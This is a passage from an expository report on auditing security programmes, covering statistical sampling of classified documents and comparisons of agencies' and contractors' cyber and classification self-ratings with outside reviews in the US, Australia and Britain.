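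When the records disagree, the reviewer should not assume that the unit's list is wrong. Central offices make clerical errors too, and a mismatch may come from another record of a disk that never existed. Under Air Mobility Command's manual, the person counting works out what an unclear entry means and explains it in a written report to the commander. The commander orders any corrections, and the control officer keeps the report so that the next person to count can check whether the corrections were made.

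## Drawing a sample and reading the result

An agency that writes tens of thousands of classified documents a year cannot check them all, so its reviewers read a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. A few hundred documents chosen at random are enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, such as a missing list of sources, however large the agency is. But a sample of that size is very unlikely to reveal a single lost report.

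### Choosing what to read

The reviewer first decides which set of documents the result should describe. Statisticians call this set the population. The two-year window that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) uses suits a check on how well staff classify now. It leaves out older documents and anything that other agencies sent, so a good result is not evidence about those.

A reviewer who wants to know whether staff fail to mark secrets has to sample documents marked unclassified, which are easy to forget. GAO reported that in March 2005, Energy Department inspectors read more than 170 unclassified documents at Sandia National Laboratories and found two that contained classified information. Two months later, in the technical library at Los Alamos, they found an unclassified document that contained secret information about nuclear weapons.

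Next the reviewer divides the population into groups, or strata, by office, document type and classification level, and plans to take some documents from each. ISOO expects its 200 documents to reflect an agency's work in these respects. Without strata, a random sample could miss a small office whose few documents are all Top Secret.

A reviewer can sample a small group more heavily than its share of the population, but she must then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose an agency wrote 9,000 Secret emails and 1,000 Top Secret reports. A proportional sample of 200 would include only 20 reports, too few to learn much about them, so she reads 100 of each. She finds faults in 40 of the emails and 10 of the reports. That is 25% of the sample, but emails make up 90% of the population, so the estimate for the whole population is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%.

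She should draw at random within each group. If she has a numbered list, a computer can pick the numbers. The Energy Department had no complete list of its classified documents, so its inspectors at Los Alamos consulted indexes, asked librarians which subjects staff had recently classified or declassified, and pulled files from the shelves. Pulling files by hand may not be random, because people tend to take a thick folder at eye level before a thin one near the floor, though GAO's auditors described some of the inspectors' selection as random.

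The follow-up notes to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) describe a better method, which the department adopted after the auditors criticised its old one. Each site tells the inspectors how many documents of each type it has created since the last inspection. The inspectors work out how many of each type they need and draw them at random from the safes. Because the totals still come from the site, the sample leaves out any safe that nobody declares.

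### Testing and counting

The reviewer tests every document against the same list of faults. The form agencies use to report their self-inspections to ISOO lists twelve. Some are visible on the page, such as an unmarked paragraph or a missing name on the "classified by" line. Others take judgement and a classification guide to find, such as information that didn't need protection at all, or didn't need it for so long.

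For its 2006 report on the Defense Department, *Managing Sensitive Information*, GAO had two analysts separately check each of 111 documents against 16 questions. Both analysts had passed the test in a Defense Department course on marking documents. They looked for places where a document treated similar information differently, and searched government websites to see whether the information was already public. Their answers matched on more than 90% of the questions, and a third analyst settled the rest. GAO questioned the classification of 29 documents (26%) and found marking errors in more than 80% of the 111.

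Agreement above 90% is good, but with 16 questions it could still leave one or two disputed answers per document. Such disagreements matter little when a fault is common, but when it is rare, the reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real faults. In July 2004, Energy Department inspectors recorded two misclassified documents among 29 at the Kansas City Plant. The plant appealed, the inspectors' office agreed that both classifications had been correct, and the fault rate fell from 7% to zero.

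The reviewer also has to decide whether to count errors or faulty documents. The Defense Department analysts recorded 213 marking errors, nearly two per document, but more than a sixth of the documents had none. The share of documents with at least one fault is usually the clearer measure, as long as the reviewer also reports what the faults were. A missing source list counts the same in that share as a paragraph wrongly classified as secret, which is much more serious.

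### The CIA's sample of its own documents

*Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2013), one of several yearly self-inspection reports the CIA has released, explains how the agency's classification specialists assembled 362 documents. The specialists chose which parts of the agency to inspect. In each part, an information management officer picked an office and a "random group" of its staff. The group then supplied a random sample of the documents and emails they had written on four specified days.

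Specifying the days helped, because authors could not pick their most careful report from the whole year. But each author decided what counted as a random selection from those days, a local officer decided which authors to ask, and all of them had some reason to avoid embarrassment.

The specialists judged that 17.4% of the documents were classified too high and 2.8% too low, and that 62% had faulty paragraph markings. If the documents' authors had handed over their better work, the true rates were higher. The CIA noted that about 81% of the sample was internal email, where a wrong classification would not affect public access or sharing with other agencies. That is a reasonable point about how much harm the faults did, but staff who misclassify their emails may well make the same mistakes in reports.

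The CIA also reported that none of its 362 documents met the rule on listing multiple sources, but it recorded only three breaches of that rule. Presumably only three documents cited multiple sources, and all three lacked the list. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%. A reviewer should always state how many documents a test applied to.

For CIA's *Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2014), specialists collected 1,648 documents. Records staff gathered more than 1,000 electronically from the agency's five main business areas, and small teams visited nine field locations. A planning memo that the CIA (2022) released contains a draft request to information staff in each of five directorates for 100 documents a month. The staff could choose any office, but had to leave out forwarded emails and replies and record how they made their selection.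 The draft included a promise that the specialists would not penalise individuals for their classification decisions, which was wise because authors who expect punishment are likely to hand over the documents they are most confident they classified correctly.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets no sample size. The CIA decided that its 2014 sample was large enough after confirming that it included documents from all five business areas. Coverage is important, but it does not show that a sample is large enough, because a sample could include every area and still have only a handful of documents from one of them.

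The CIA's figures from different years are hard to compare. In 2012 its specialists inspected a single administrative unit at headquarters and found no documents classified at the wrong level. A year later they found that about 20% were. The CIA had noted that the administrative unit's staff were more familiar with policy than the operational staff it inspected in 2011, so the increase probably reflects the choice of unit more than any decline in the CIA's work.

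Between 2013 and 2014, the share of documents classified too high fell from 17.4% to 9.0%, while the share classified too low rose from 2.8% to 14.5%. Chance would be very unlikely to produce such large changes in random samples of this size. But the CIA had also changed where the documents came from, so nobody can tell how much its staff's classification decisions had changed. The share with faulty paragraph markings rose from 62% to 85.4%, but in 2014 the specialists applied what they called a very conservative standard. Only 72 documents met it fully, and 151 met it in part.

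The CIA credited an information campaign with roughly halving its staff's misuse of one restriction on sharing, from about 8% of documents to 4.1%. The campaign may have worked, but this is hard to establish because the sample changed. To know whether it is improving, an agency needs to keep the population, the sampling method and the checklist the same for several years.

### What 34% of 161 documents can tell us

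The 34% fault rate that the Information Security Oversight Office found in fiscal year 2024 came from outside reviewers, but it needs just as much care. The easiest way to see how much chance could have affected it is to start by treating the 161 documents, from five agencies, as one random sample. The usual 95% range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of faulty documents and n is the number that the reviewers read. With p = 0.34 and n = 161, the range extends about 7 percentage points either way, from 27% to 41%. If reviewers drew many fresh samples and worked out a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

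The sample averaged about 32 documents per agency. At that size, the margin of error grows to about 16 points, so a result of 34% at one agency could mean anything from 18% to 50%. That range is too wide to rank the agencies, or to tell an agency head much beyond whether the problem is common.

The formula does not include the size of the agency, so a sample of 200 is nearly as precise for a million documents as for 10,000. ISOO's goal of reading about 1% of an agency's derivatively classified documents therefore produces very uneven results. ISOO would read 10 documents at an agency that reported 1,000, and 10,000 at one that reported a million, which is far more than it needs and probably more than its staff could manage. A fixed sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 7 points everywhere, which makes agencies easier to compare. But a percentage is easier on small agencies, some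 of which could not have supplied 200 documents.

The range of 27% to 41% is also too narrow for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about agencies in general. The 161 documents came from only five agencies, and documents from the same agency tend to resemble each other, because their authors had the same training and use the same software. The thirty-second document from one agency therefore adds less information than a document from an agency that ISOO has not yet visited. Statisticians call this clustering, and measure its cost with the design effect:

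design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of documents from each agency, and ρ (rho) measures how alike documents from the same agency are, from 0 if they are no more alike than documents from different agencies to 1 if they are all the same. ISOO has not published a value for ρ, but in 2015 it found marking discrepancies in more than 70% of the documents at two agencies, against 49.2% across all nine it visited. Differences this large suggest a ρ of about 0.1.

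With m = 32 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.1, or 4.1. Dividing 161 by 4.1 gives 39, so the 161 documents give about as much precision as 39 documents from 39 different agencies. The range widens to between 19% and 49%. Five agencies are also too few to estimate reliably how much agencies vary, and the standard correction for this widens the range further, to roughly 13% to 55%.

Even the widest range assumes that ISOO picked the five agencies at random. During 2024 it began using data to choose agencies, and its method for 2025 considers their size, security incidents, training records and past inspection results. This is a sensible way to send a small staff where they are most likely to find faults, but the average fault rate they find will tend to be higher than the rate across the whole government. A random sample is better for measuring that rate, and an inspectorate that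 has the resources for both kinds of sample should report their results separately.

ISOO visited all five agencies, so a reader who cares only about those five can ignore how they differ from the rest of the government. The reader would still need to know how many documents each agency had written, to give larger agencies more weight.

The 34% is good evidence that marking errors were common where ISOO looked, but it doesn't reliably show progress since 2015, because the two groups of agencies may have been quite different. Returning to the same agency avoids that problem, and ISOO planned follow-up visits for 2016, with smaller samples than a full review. But small samples make improvement hard to detect. If a first visit found faults in half of 200 documents and the inspectors read 50 on their return, the rate would have to fall by about 15 percentage points for them to be confident that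 it had fallen at all.

### Faults that a sample will miss

Missing documents are, one hopes, much rarer than marking errors. Suppose a unit holds N items, of which D are missing or faulty, and the reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance that she misses every one of the D is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the samples she could draw, and the top counts those without a single faulty item.

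If one item out of 1,000 is missing and the reviewer checks 200, the formula reduces to 800/1,000, so she has an 80% chance of not detecting the loss. If five are missing, her sample will still include none of them about a third of the time. For a 95% chance of detecting a single missing item, she would have to check 950 of the 1,000, and checking all of them would take little more work.

For a large population, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the fault rate. If 1% of the documents are faulty, she must read 299 before the chance of missing all the faults drops below 5%. The Energy Department's revised method requires the same number when every document sampled is clean, because its inspectors wanted 95% confidence that at least 99% of documents were right. If they find one fault, they need to read 473 in total to reach the same conclusion.

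Smaller collections need smaller samples, but the sample must be a larger share of the total. If a unit holds 200 documents and two are faulty, the reviewer must read 155 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The same arithmetic gives the highest fault rate that remains plausible after a clean result. If 1.5% of an agency's documents are faulty, a random sample of 200 will still come up clean about one time in twenty. A clean sample of 200 therefore cannot rule out a fault rate of about 1.5%, or 750 faulty documents at an agency with 50,000. Dividing 3 by the number of documents in the sample gives a good estimate of this highest plausible rate.

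| Documents read | Margin if 34% are faulty | Highest plausible fault rate if none are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 29 points | 26% |
| 32 | 16 points | 9% |
| 161 | 7 points | 1.8% |
| 200 | 7 points | 1.5% |
| 299 | 5 points | 1.0% |

The figures assume a random sample from a large population, and the margin for 10 documents is only a rough guide.

Between 2000 and 2005, the Energy Department's inspectors read 12,170 documents in 34 reviews and judged that only 20, or 0.16%, were misclassified. They found no misclassified documents in 25 of the reviews, but 16 of those 25 covered fewer than 299 documents, too few to establish a fault rate below 1%. At the Sandia Site Office they read 12, and finding no errors in 12 documents is compatible with a fault rate of 22%. The department may well have been as good as its record suggests, though, since ISOO officials considered its programme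 much better than the average agency's.

ISOO's samples of original classification decisions are even smaller. It aims to read three to five such documents at each agency that has any, and finding no faults in five is compatible with a fault rate as high as 45%. Many agencies make few or no original decisions, so it would often be practical for ISOO to read them all.

Items whose loss would do the most harm need a full count, like Air Mobility Command's yearly count of Top Secret documents. A simple random sample of files on a classified network is as likely to select a routine email as a weapon design. Stratifying lets the reviewer take more items from the sensitive groups, but checking only part of a group could easily miss a single fault, such as a lost document or an unrecorded copy of an AI model's weights.

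At Los Alamos, the most sensitive documents got less scrutiny than the rest. The inspectors had agreed with laboratory officials not to request documents about how to control or detonate nuclear weapons. There are good reasons to show such documents to as few people as possible, but someone with access still has to check every one of them, because the inspectors' clean sample was no evidence about documents excluded from it.

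### How a unit can spoil a sample

All these calculations assume that the reviewer chose the items. If the unit chose them, no formula can correct the result, and a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of what the unit wanted to show.

GAO's auditors visited six Energy Department sites and found that inspectors had obtained documents in very different ways. At Los Alamos, inspectors could enter any vault or library and choose any documents except those on the two excluded subjects. At a National Nuclear Security Administration service centre in Albuquerque, officials selected documents from several places, and the inspectors chose from those. The inspectors found five misclassified documents out of 449 at Los Alamos in May 2005 and none out of 840 in Albuquerque that July.

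If both places had the same true fault rate, all five faults would fall at Los Alamos by chance only about one time in 200. Officials' selection of documents could explain the difference, or the work itself could, because a weapons laboratory probably has harder classification decisions to make than a service centre. The department's inspection reports do not show which explanation is right, because none of the 34 that GAO examined described how the inspectors obtained their documents.

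A reviewer can often detect this sort of selection by comparing the sample with the unit's own totals. If four-fifths of what a unit writes is email but its sample is mostly finished reports, someone has picked which documents to include. A sample from only a few authors, or only from the weeks just after a training course, is also suspicious. The reviewer can also draw a few documents herself and check whether they have more faults than the ones the unit selected.

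Long notice makes a sample less reliable even when the reviewer draws every document herself, because staff have time to correct the documents first. Some notice is hard to avoid. Energy Department inspectors sent each site dozens of detailed questions in advance, which let a team finish its visit in two to five days. The CIA's specialists had to coordinate extensively with field offices to avoid disrupting operations.

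ISOO assesses agencies on how well they prepare for its inspections. In 2024 it found one of the five agencies notably unprepared, with high staff turnover and a single small team running four security programmes. That finding was useful, but assessing preparation also rewards agencies that correct their documents just before the inspectors arrive.

Corrections that staff make after a review is announced usually show in the dates. The reviewer may see a burst of edited files and new source lists between the announcement and the visit, or far fewer faults in documents written after the announcement. She can avoid most of the problem by sampling only documents from before the announcement and reading the versions in the backups.

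A unit that destroys its worst documents before a review changes the population being sampled, so even a perfectly random sample will give too good a result. The destruction records will show an unusual number of entries in the weeks before the visit, though this can be innocent, as on the Defense Department's yearly clean-out days. If nobody recorded the destruction, the register will have gaps. The reviewer may still find copies of the destroyed documents in other offices. Copies held elsewhere are also a good test for late corrections to markings, because the unit cannot easily change them.

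## Self-ratings compared with outside checks of the same organisations

A unit that chooses which of its documents are reviewed can make itself look good. The most direct evidence of how often this happens, and how much difference it makes, comes from organisations that rated themselves and were then checked by an outsider. Ideally, the outsider would check the same items against the same checklist at about the same time, without knowing the organisation's own answers, so that little except the change of reviewer could explain a difference. The public comparisons from the United States, Australia and Britain all fail at least one of these conditions, and some fail most.

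### Marking faults in American documents

In their self-inspections for 2015, US agencies checked documents for two markings that had become compulsory under Obama's 2009 order. The first identifies the person who derivatively classified the document, and the second lists the sources if there is more than one. According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), agencies checked 95,394 documents for the first marking and reported that 76.78% met the rule. They checked 85,685 for the second and reported that 68.98% did. In the same year, ISOO's inspectors read 1,184 documents at nine agencies and found marking faults in 582 of them, or 49.2%.

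Each of the agencies' percentages concerns one marking, while ISOO counted a document as faulty if anything was wrong with its markings. A document that names its classifier but has an unmarked paragraph would pass the agencies' first check and fail ISOO's. The difference in results therefore does not by itself show that the agencies missed faults that ISOO caught.

A rough calculation combines the two agency figures. Suppose reviewers had checked the same documents for both markings. If every document without a classifier's name also lacked its sources, 31% would have had at least one of the two faults. If no document had both faults, 54% would have had one. If the two faults were unrelated, the share would be

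1 − (0.7678 × 0.6898) = 0.47

or 47%, which is close to ISOO's 49.2%. The calculation is crude, because the second rule applies only to documents with several sources, and ISOO was also looking for faults that the two questions left out. Still, the published figures do not show that agencies were laxer than ISOO. They do not show that agencies were equally strict either.

The two sets of documents also came from different mixes of agencies. The agencies' own figures pool the results of every agency that reported, so an agency that read tens of thousands of documents counts for far more than one that read fifty. ISOO's inspectors read an average of about 130 documents at each agency.

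The agencies' own reviewers found many faults. Going by their percentages, about 22,000 documents did not properly identify the classifier and about 26,600 lacked a proper source list, while ISOO recorded 836 marking errors of all kinds on its visits. Internal reviewers can also be strict. The year before, the CIA's specialists reported a higher fault rate for paragraph markings alone than ISOO found for all markings in 2015.

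Two other items on the form can be compared more fairly, because ISOO checked the same rules on its visits. About 41% of agencies reported that they fully met the rule on performance reviews for staff who handle classified information, and ISOO found that three of the nine it visited did. The other rule requires training for staff who derivatively classify documents. Of the agencies that answered this question, 70% reported that all such staff had taken the training, and ISOO found the same at seven of the nine. Nine agencies are too few for a precise comparison, but on these two rules the agencies' answers, taken together, look about right.

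An agency could truthfully report that everyone had taken the course for derivative classifiers while its staff went on marking documents wrongly. ISOO looked at what the training covered as well as who had attended. At four of the nine agencies, the course left out required topics. At three agencies with otherwise strong training, some staff did not understand basic points such as the difference between original and derivative classification.

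### Australian claims of full compliance

When auditors began checking Australian bodies' yearly self-ratings against evidence, Policy 10, the cyber security part of the Protective Security Policy Framework, required four technical measures, including installing security updates and restricting administrator rights. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, had chosen these "Top Four" measures as the most important.

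In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits the federal government for Parliament, published a check of three bodies that had rated themselves in 2018–19 as having fully implemented at least one of the four measures. Two of them were each wrong about one measure. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not fully restricted administrator rights, and the Attorney-General's Department had not fully kept its operating systems up to date. The Future Fund, which invests money for the government, was right about both measures it claimed.

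The Attorney-General's Department ran the framework at the time and wrote the guidance on Policy 10. If it could misrate itself, organisations that knew the rules less well probably could too.

The errors may not have been large. ANAO advised the Prime Minister's department to document that staff still needed their administrator rights, and the Attorney-General's Department to assess and record the risk whenever it did not install an update as required. These failures matter because gaps are easily forgotten when exceptions go unrecorded, but they are much less serious than having no protection. There were also only three bodies, and if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true share of wrong claims could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

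The audit was better at detecting ratings that were too high than ratings that were too low, because ANAO reported on accuracy only for bodies that claimed full implementation of a measure. A body that had fully implemented a measure but rated itself lower would not have been reported as inaccurate.

Across the whole government, the self-ratings may have been roughly accurate. In 2018–19, 28% of the bodies that had to follow the framework reported fully implementing Policy 10. In its performance audits since 2014, ANAO found that 24% of the bodies it examined had complied with the Top Four. The years and requirements differ slightly, and ANAO chose which bodies to audit, so the similar results may be partly coincidental. They also don't tell a minister whether a particular department's rating is accurate, because the overall rate can be right even if some departments overrate themselves and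 others underrate themselves.

### Checks on the largest departments

ANAO also examines cyber security ratings when it audits the accounts of the largest bodies. This is a useful second source because ANAO picks these bodies by their share of the government's income, spending, assets and debts, not because of suspicions about their security.

ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2021) reported worse results than the earlier audit. Auditors looked at the 2019–20 ratings of 18 departments and agencies, mainly as they applied to financial and personnel systems, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. Five had rated themselves "managing", the level the policy required, which meant they had all of the Top Four in place and had considered four further measures. Only one had evidence to support its rating. The other four either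 could not produce evidence or produced evidence that did not support the claim.

These four ratings were not necessarily false. A department can install every update but keep poor records, and an auditor who finds no records cannot distinguish it from a department that installed none. But without good records, the department could not be very confident that it had installed every update either, so it should not have claimed the rating.

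Auditors found that some of the 13 bodies that gave themselves lower ratings had met requirements they had reported as incomplete. The bodies attributed the disagreement to how they had read the scope and intent of the rules.

In the next year's audit, two of 19 bodies rated themselves "managing", and both had the evidence, according to iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*. The number of claims had fallen from five, perhaps because some departments withdrew theirs after auditors asked for proof. If so, the outside check improved the self-ratings without replacing them. But two bodies is a very small number, and their success does not outweigh the four failures of the year before.

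According to ANAO's *Annual Report 2022–23*, 80% of 97 bodies had rated themselves fully effective or better, as of June 2021, at removing access when staff left or changed roles. But in the 2021–22 audits, 119 of 144 bodies had no effective way to monitor whether former users were still accessing their systems, and 53 had no policy that covered the removal of access or set a deadline for it.

Only 25 bodies, then, had effective monitoring. Even if all 25 were among the roughly 78 that had rated themselves highly, more than two-thirds of those 78 would have lacked it, assuming that the auditors examined all of them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because removing an account and monitoring for its later use are separate controls, and a body could do the first well but neglect the second. The 144 also included bodies outside the group of 97.

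Monitoring former staff's accounts matters because their access is not always removed when they leave. ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26* found that the Attorney-General's Department was not removing departing staff from its network promptly, and that some users had accessed its financial system after leaving. The department's own reviews, which were supposed to investigate such cases, were not working effectively.

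### The 2024–25 ratings

ANAO, Parliament's auditor, had been pointing out for years that no one was checking the ratings. In its 2021 audit of the three bodies' claims, it recommended that the Attorney-General's Department obtain some assurance that they were accurate, and the department agreed only "in principle". *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework*, which examined how the department ran the scheme, criticised the department for not addressing the risk of optimism bias.

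The Department of Home Affairs now runs the framework. In its *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25*, 92% of bodies rated their overall compliance "effective", 8% "moderate" and none "low". ASD released its own figures in the same month, February 2026 (GovTech Review, *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed*, 2026). These showed that only 22% of government bodies had reached the required level on all eight of ASD's recommended measures, the Essential Eight, which include the original four. That level had been compulsory since July 2022 for bodies that follow the framework, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

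These figures measure different things, so one is not a check on the other, and a body can honestly contribute to both. The overall rating combines six areas of security, and the area that includes cyber security had the lowest share of "effective" ratings, at 79%. A department can therefore fall short on a compulsory cyber measure and still rate itself effective overall. The 92% alone gives too favourable a picture, even if no one has exaggerated.

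The largest bodies are rating themselves lower. ANAO found that only one of 22 reported full compliance with the Essential Eight as of June 2025, compared with five the year before. Their security may have deteriorated, but ANAO said the bodies may have changed how they assess themselves, or the requirements may have changed. Changes to the requirements have lowered ratings before. After ASD tightened them in November 2023, the share of government bodies that reached the required level on all eight measures fell from 25% to 15%.

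Home Affairs plans to pilot outside verification of some of the 2024–25 ratings. IDM reports that the aim is to counter the optimism bias common in self-assessment. SEN News' *Department of Home Affairs Seeks PSPF Assurance Capability Support* reported that the department has been looking for a contractor to help it build the checks. The pilot's results do not appear to be public yet, and they may not name individual organisations when they are. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publishes its own findings only as anonymous totals, because details about a particular body's weaknesses could attract attackers.

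At least one department has already improved the evidence for its self-ratings. ANAO's 2026 audit of the Department of Parliamentary Services, which runs Parliament's computer network, found little evidence for the department's earlier self-assessments, but the department had tested its controls before completing the 2024–25 one. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reported that the audit also found seven of the eight measures below the required standard and the department's lists of important systems and information out of date.

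### Britain's first year of outside review

Britain has the best-designed comparison but has published the least about its results. Before April 2023, departments completed a yearly "security health check" that no one else validated. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) records that officials used the answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum cyber standards in 2022. Although this estimate was low, the auditors still regarded the data as too limited and subjective to give the government a good understanding of how well departments could withstand an attack.

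Under GovAssure, the scheme that replaced the health check, 35 organisations rated 72 of their critical computer systems between April 2023 and July 2024. Independent assessors then reviewed 58 of the ratings. They had to review every system that supported critical national infrastructure or belonged to a lead department (one responsible for other public bodies), whether or not the department was under suspicion. Departments and assessors judged each system against the same framework, using evidence the department had collected.

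In *Government cyber resilience*, the auditors concluded that departments had "largely overestimated" their resilience, particularly those with less mature security. The assessors found several basic safeguards at a low level across departments, including tracking equipment and software, watching for intruders, and planning responses to attacks. In April 2024 officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

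The only published measure of the gap is the phrase "largely overestimated", which could mean that most departments rated themselves slightly too high or that some rated themselves far too high. The size of the corrections may appear in the government's report on the lessons of the first year, but the Cabinet Office's *GovAssure* page offers that report only to people with a government email address. There is a security argument for keeping individual systems' results secret, but it is harder to see how an attacker could use the average difference between departments' ratings and the assessors' ratings.

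The gap between the departments' self-ratings and the assessors' ratings was probably larger than it appears, because the assessors were reviewing the self-ratings and knew what each department had claimed. Reviewers who start from someone else's answer tend to stay near it, even when they try to be independent, and they may hesitate to overturn a borderline rating submitted with supporting evidence.

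The 72 systems were not typical of government computing. Departments chose which critical systems to put forward, and most put forward between one and three. The scheme excluded "legacy" systems, and officials believed that those assessed were a small proportion of all critical systems. The National Audit Office studied only systems at the "official" level, not those holding Secret or Top Secret material. The results therefore show that departments overrated particular systems they knew would face outside review, but not how accurately anyone rates a classified network.

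*UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reported a claim by Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, that assurance scores were rising every year, though not fast enough to match the threat. Knowlton-Hung gave no figures for the gap between departments' ratings and assessors' ratings. The gap may have narrowed as departments learned what assessors expect, or stayed the same while both ratings rose. The trend is also harder to interpret because departments assess different systems from year to year.

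### A contractor's score

The widest published gap between a self-rating and an outside check is at MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts. Its contracts with the US Army and Air Force required it to follow a federal standard for protecting sensitive information, which has 110 requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most of the requirements it does not meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

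In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104 to the Defense Department. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's announcement *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. A score of 104 means that the company had failed only a handful of requirements. A score of −142 means that it had lost 252 points and, at a maximum of five points each, failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements. The two scores differ by 246 points, nearly four-fifths of the whole scale.

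The scores were 18 months apart, and the company's security could have changed in that time. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the standard at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. It also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of the systems involved, so that score must have had little basis.

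An insider, not the outside consultant, exposed the gap between MORSECORP's self-rating and its true score. The case came from a lawsuit by Kevin Berich, whom Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies as the company's head of security. MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Defense Department's system until June 2023, almost a year after the consultant's warning and three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

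According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), the MORSECORP settlement was the first under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, to rest on a contractor's failure to correct its own score after receiving a lower outside one. The case is an important legal precedent, but it provides almost no evidence of how accurate the average contractor's score is, because companies whose scores hold up under an outside check do not appear in Justice Department press releases.

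### How much the comparisons can prove

The table sets out how well each comparison was designed, because the results are worth very different amounts.

| Comparison | Did both sides test the same thing? | How the outsiders came to look | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US documents, 2015 | No | Inspection visits to nine agencies | Unclear who was stricter |
| Australia, 2018–19 ratings | Yes | Audit of selected bodies | Two of three bodies wrong on one measure |
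| Australia, 2019–20 ratings | Mostly | Audits of the largest bodies | Four of five top ratings lacked support, and some low ratings were too low |
| Australia, the next year's audit | Mostly | Audits of the largest bodies | Both top ratings had support |
| Australia, departing staff | No, only related controls | Audits of accounts | Ratings look too high |
| Britain, 2023–24 | Yes | The role of the department or system | Ratings mostly too high |
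| MORSECORP | Yes, 18 months apart | A consultant, then a lawsuit | 246 points too high |

When an organisation and an outside reviewer tested the same thing, the organisation usually rated itself too high. This is reasonably good evidence about the direction of the gap between the two ratings, especially since it comes from two countries with different scoring systems.

Unsupported claims are weaker evidence of bias when few agencies meet the standard, because honest mistakes will then mostly be overstatements. If 10 of 100 agencies meet a standard and a tenth of each group misjudge themselves, nine of the 10 that meet it will claim to, and so will nine of the 90 that do not. Half of the 18 claims will be wrong even though no agency leans towards optimism. Few Australian bodies met the full standard, so honest confusion could account for some of their unsupported claims.

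The same effect may partly explain why the least mature British departments overrated themselves most, since a department at the bottom of a scale can only err by rating itself too high. But MORSECORP's 246-point gap is far too large to explain this way, and if departments were as likely to underrate themselves as to overrate themselves, British auditors would probably have seen more underrating among the stronger ones.

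For a reviewer deciding which self-ratings to check, where the errors are matters more than why they occur. In the example, one of the 82 agencies that admit to falling short is mistaken, compared with half of the 18 that claim full compliance. A reviewer with time for 18 visits should spend them on the agencies that claim full compliance, as ANAO did with its three bodies in 2021. She should not report the 50% error rate she finds there as the rate for all self-ratings, which in the example is 10%.

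Nobody can give a credible average for the size of the gap between self-ratings and outside checks. The Australian results record whether a claim was supported, but not how far off it was. Britain has not published its corrections, and MORSECORP's case became public because it was extreme. The number of organisations is also tiny. Even if the five Australian bodies that claimed "managing" in 2019–20 were a random sample, the share of unsupported claims across all such bodies could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

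Auditors who visit suspect organisations first will find more exaggeration than is typical. This can't fully explain the overrating, which also appeared when ANAO chose the largest bodies for its yearly audits and when systems were chosen by their role under the British rules. But it may well affect other results. For example, the Department of Parliamentary Services had suffered a well-known cyber attack in 2019, which gave auditors an obvious reason to take an interest.

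The choice of which systems to review can also hide faults. British departments made that choice themselves, and a system that a department has lost track of isn't rated by the department or by outside reviewers. A department's self-rating and its outside rating can therefore agree perfectly and both be too high.

Home Affairs could settle much of this with its pilot. It would need to draw some of the bodies at random from all 100 that rated themselves for 2024–25, including those that gave themselves low marks. The assessors would have to rate each body before seeing its self-rating. Home Affairs could then publish how many ratings the assessors raised, how many they lowered and by how much, without naming any department.

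## Where review by an organisation's own staff fails

A pilot of that kind would measure how far departments misjudge themselves but wouldn't explain why, and the remedy depends on the reason. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules needs training, while one who is afraid of her manager needs someone else to report to. Most causes leave evidence that a sceptical reader can look for without repeating the whole review.

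### Not knowing the rules, or not reaching the material

Some reviewers miss faults because nobody has trained them to recognise them. Three of the nine agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office visited in 2015 were not reading documents properly, or at all, in their self-inspections. One agency gave its security staff no specialist training. Three still had regulations that cited President Clinton's 1995 executive order, five years after President Obama's had replaced it.

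Reviewers also need a current classification guide to judge whether a paragraph deserves protection. The rules require agencies to review their guides at least every five years, but two of the nine agencies had not reviewed some of theirs for more than ten. Even a careful reviewer using such an old guide may approve the classification of information that stopped needing protection years ago.

This problem usually shows in the mix of findings. A reviewer who can see only what is missing from the page will report missing names and dates, but hardly ever a document classified at the wrong level. The same pattern could also mean that the staff classify well. To find out, someone can slip a few documents with known faults into the sample and count how many the reviewer catches.

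Other reviewers know the rules but lack access to the material. The need-to-know rule applies to reviewers too, so a security officer may have no access to the most sensitive programme. Reviewers can also lack access to computer systems. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) records that the agency's frequent security reviews of people with special computer privileges concentrated on its main office network and did not cover people with similar privileges on the separate systems that operational units ran themselves.

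One way to check whether reviewers are being kept out of sensitive places is to compare the places they have visited over several years with the places that produce or hold secrets. If they visit the same administrative offices every year and never the most secretive units, they are probably going only where they are allowed.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

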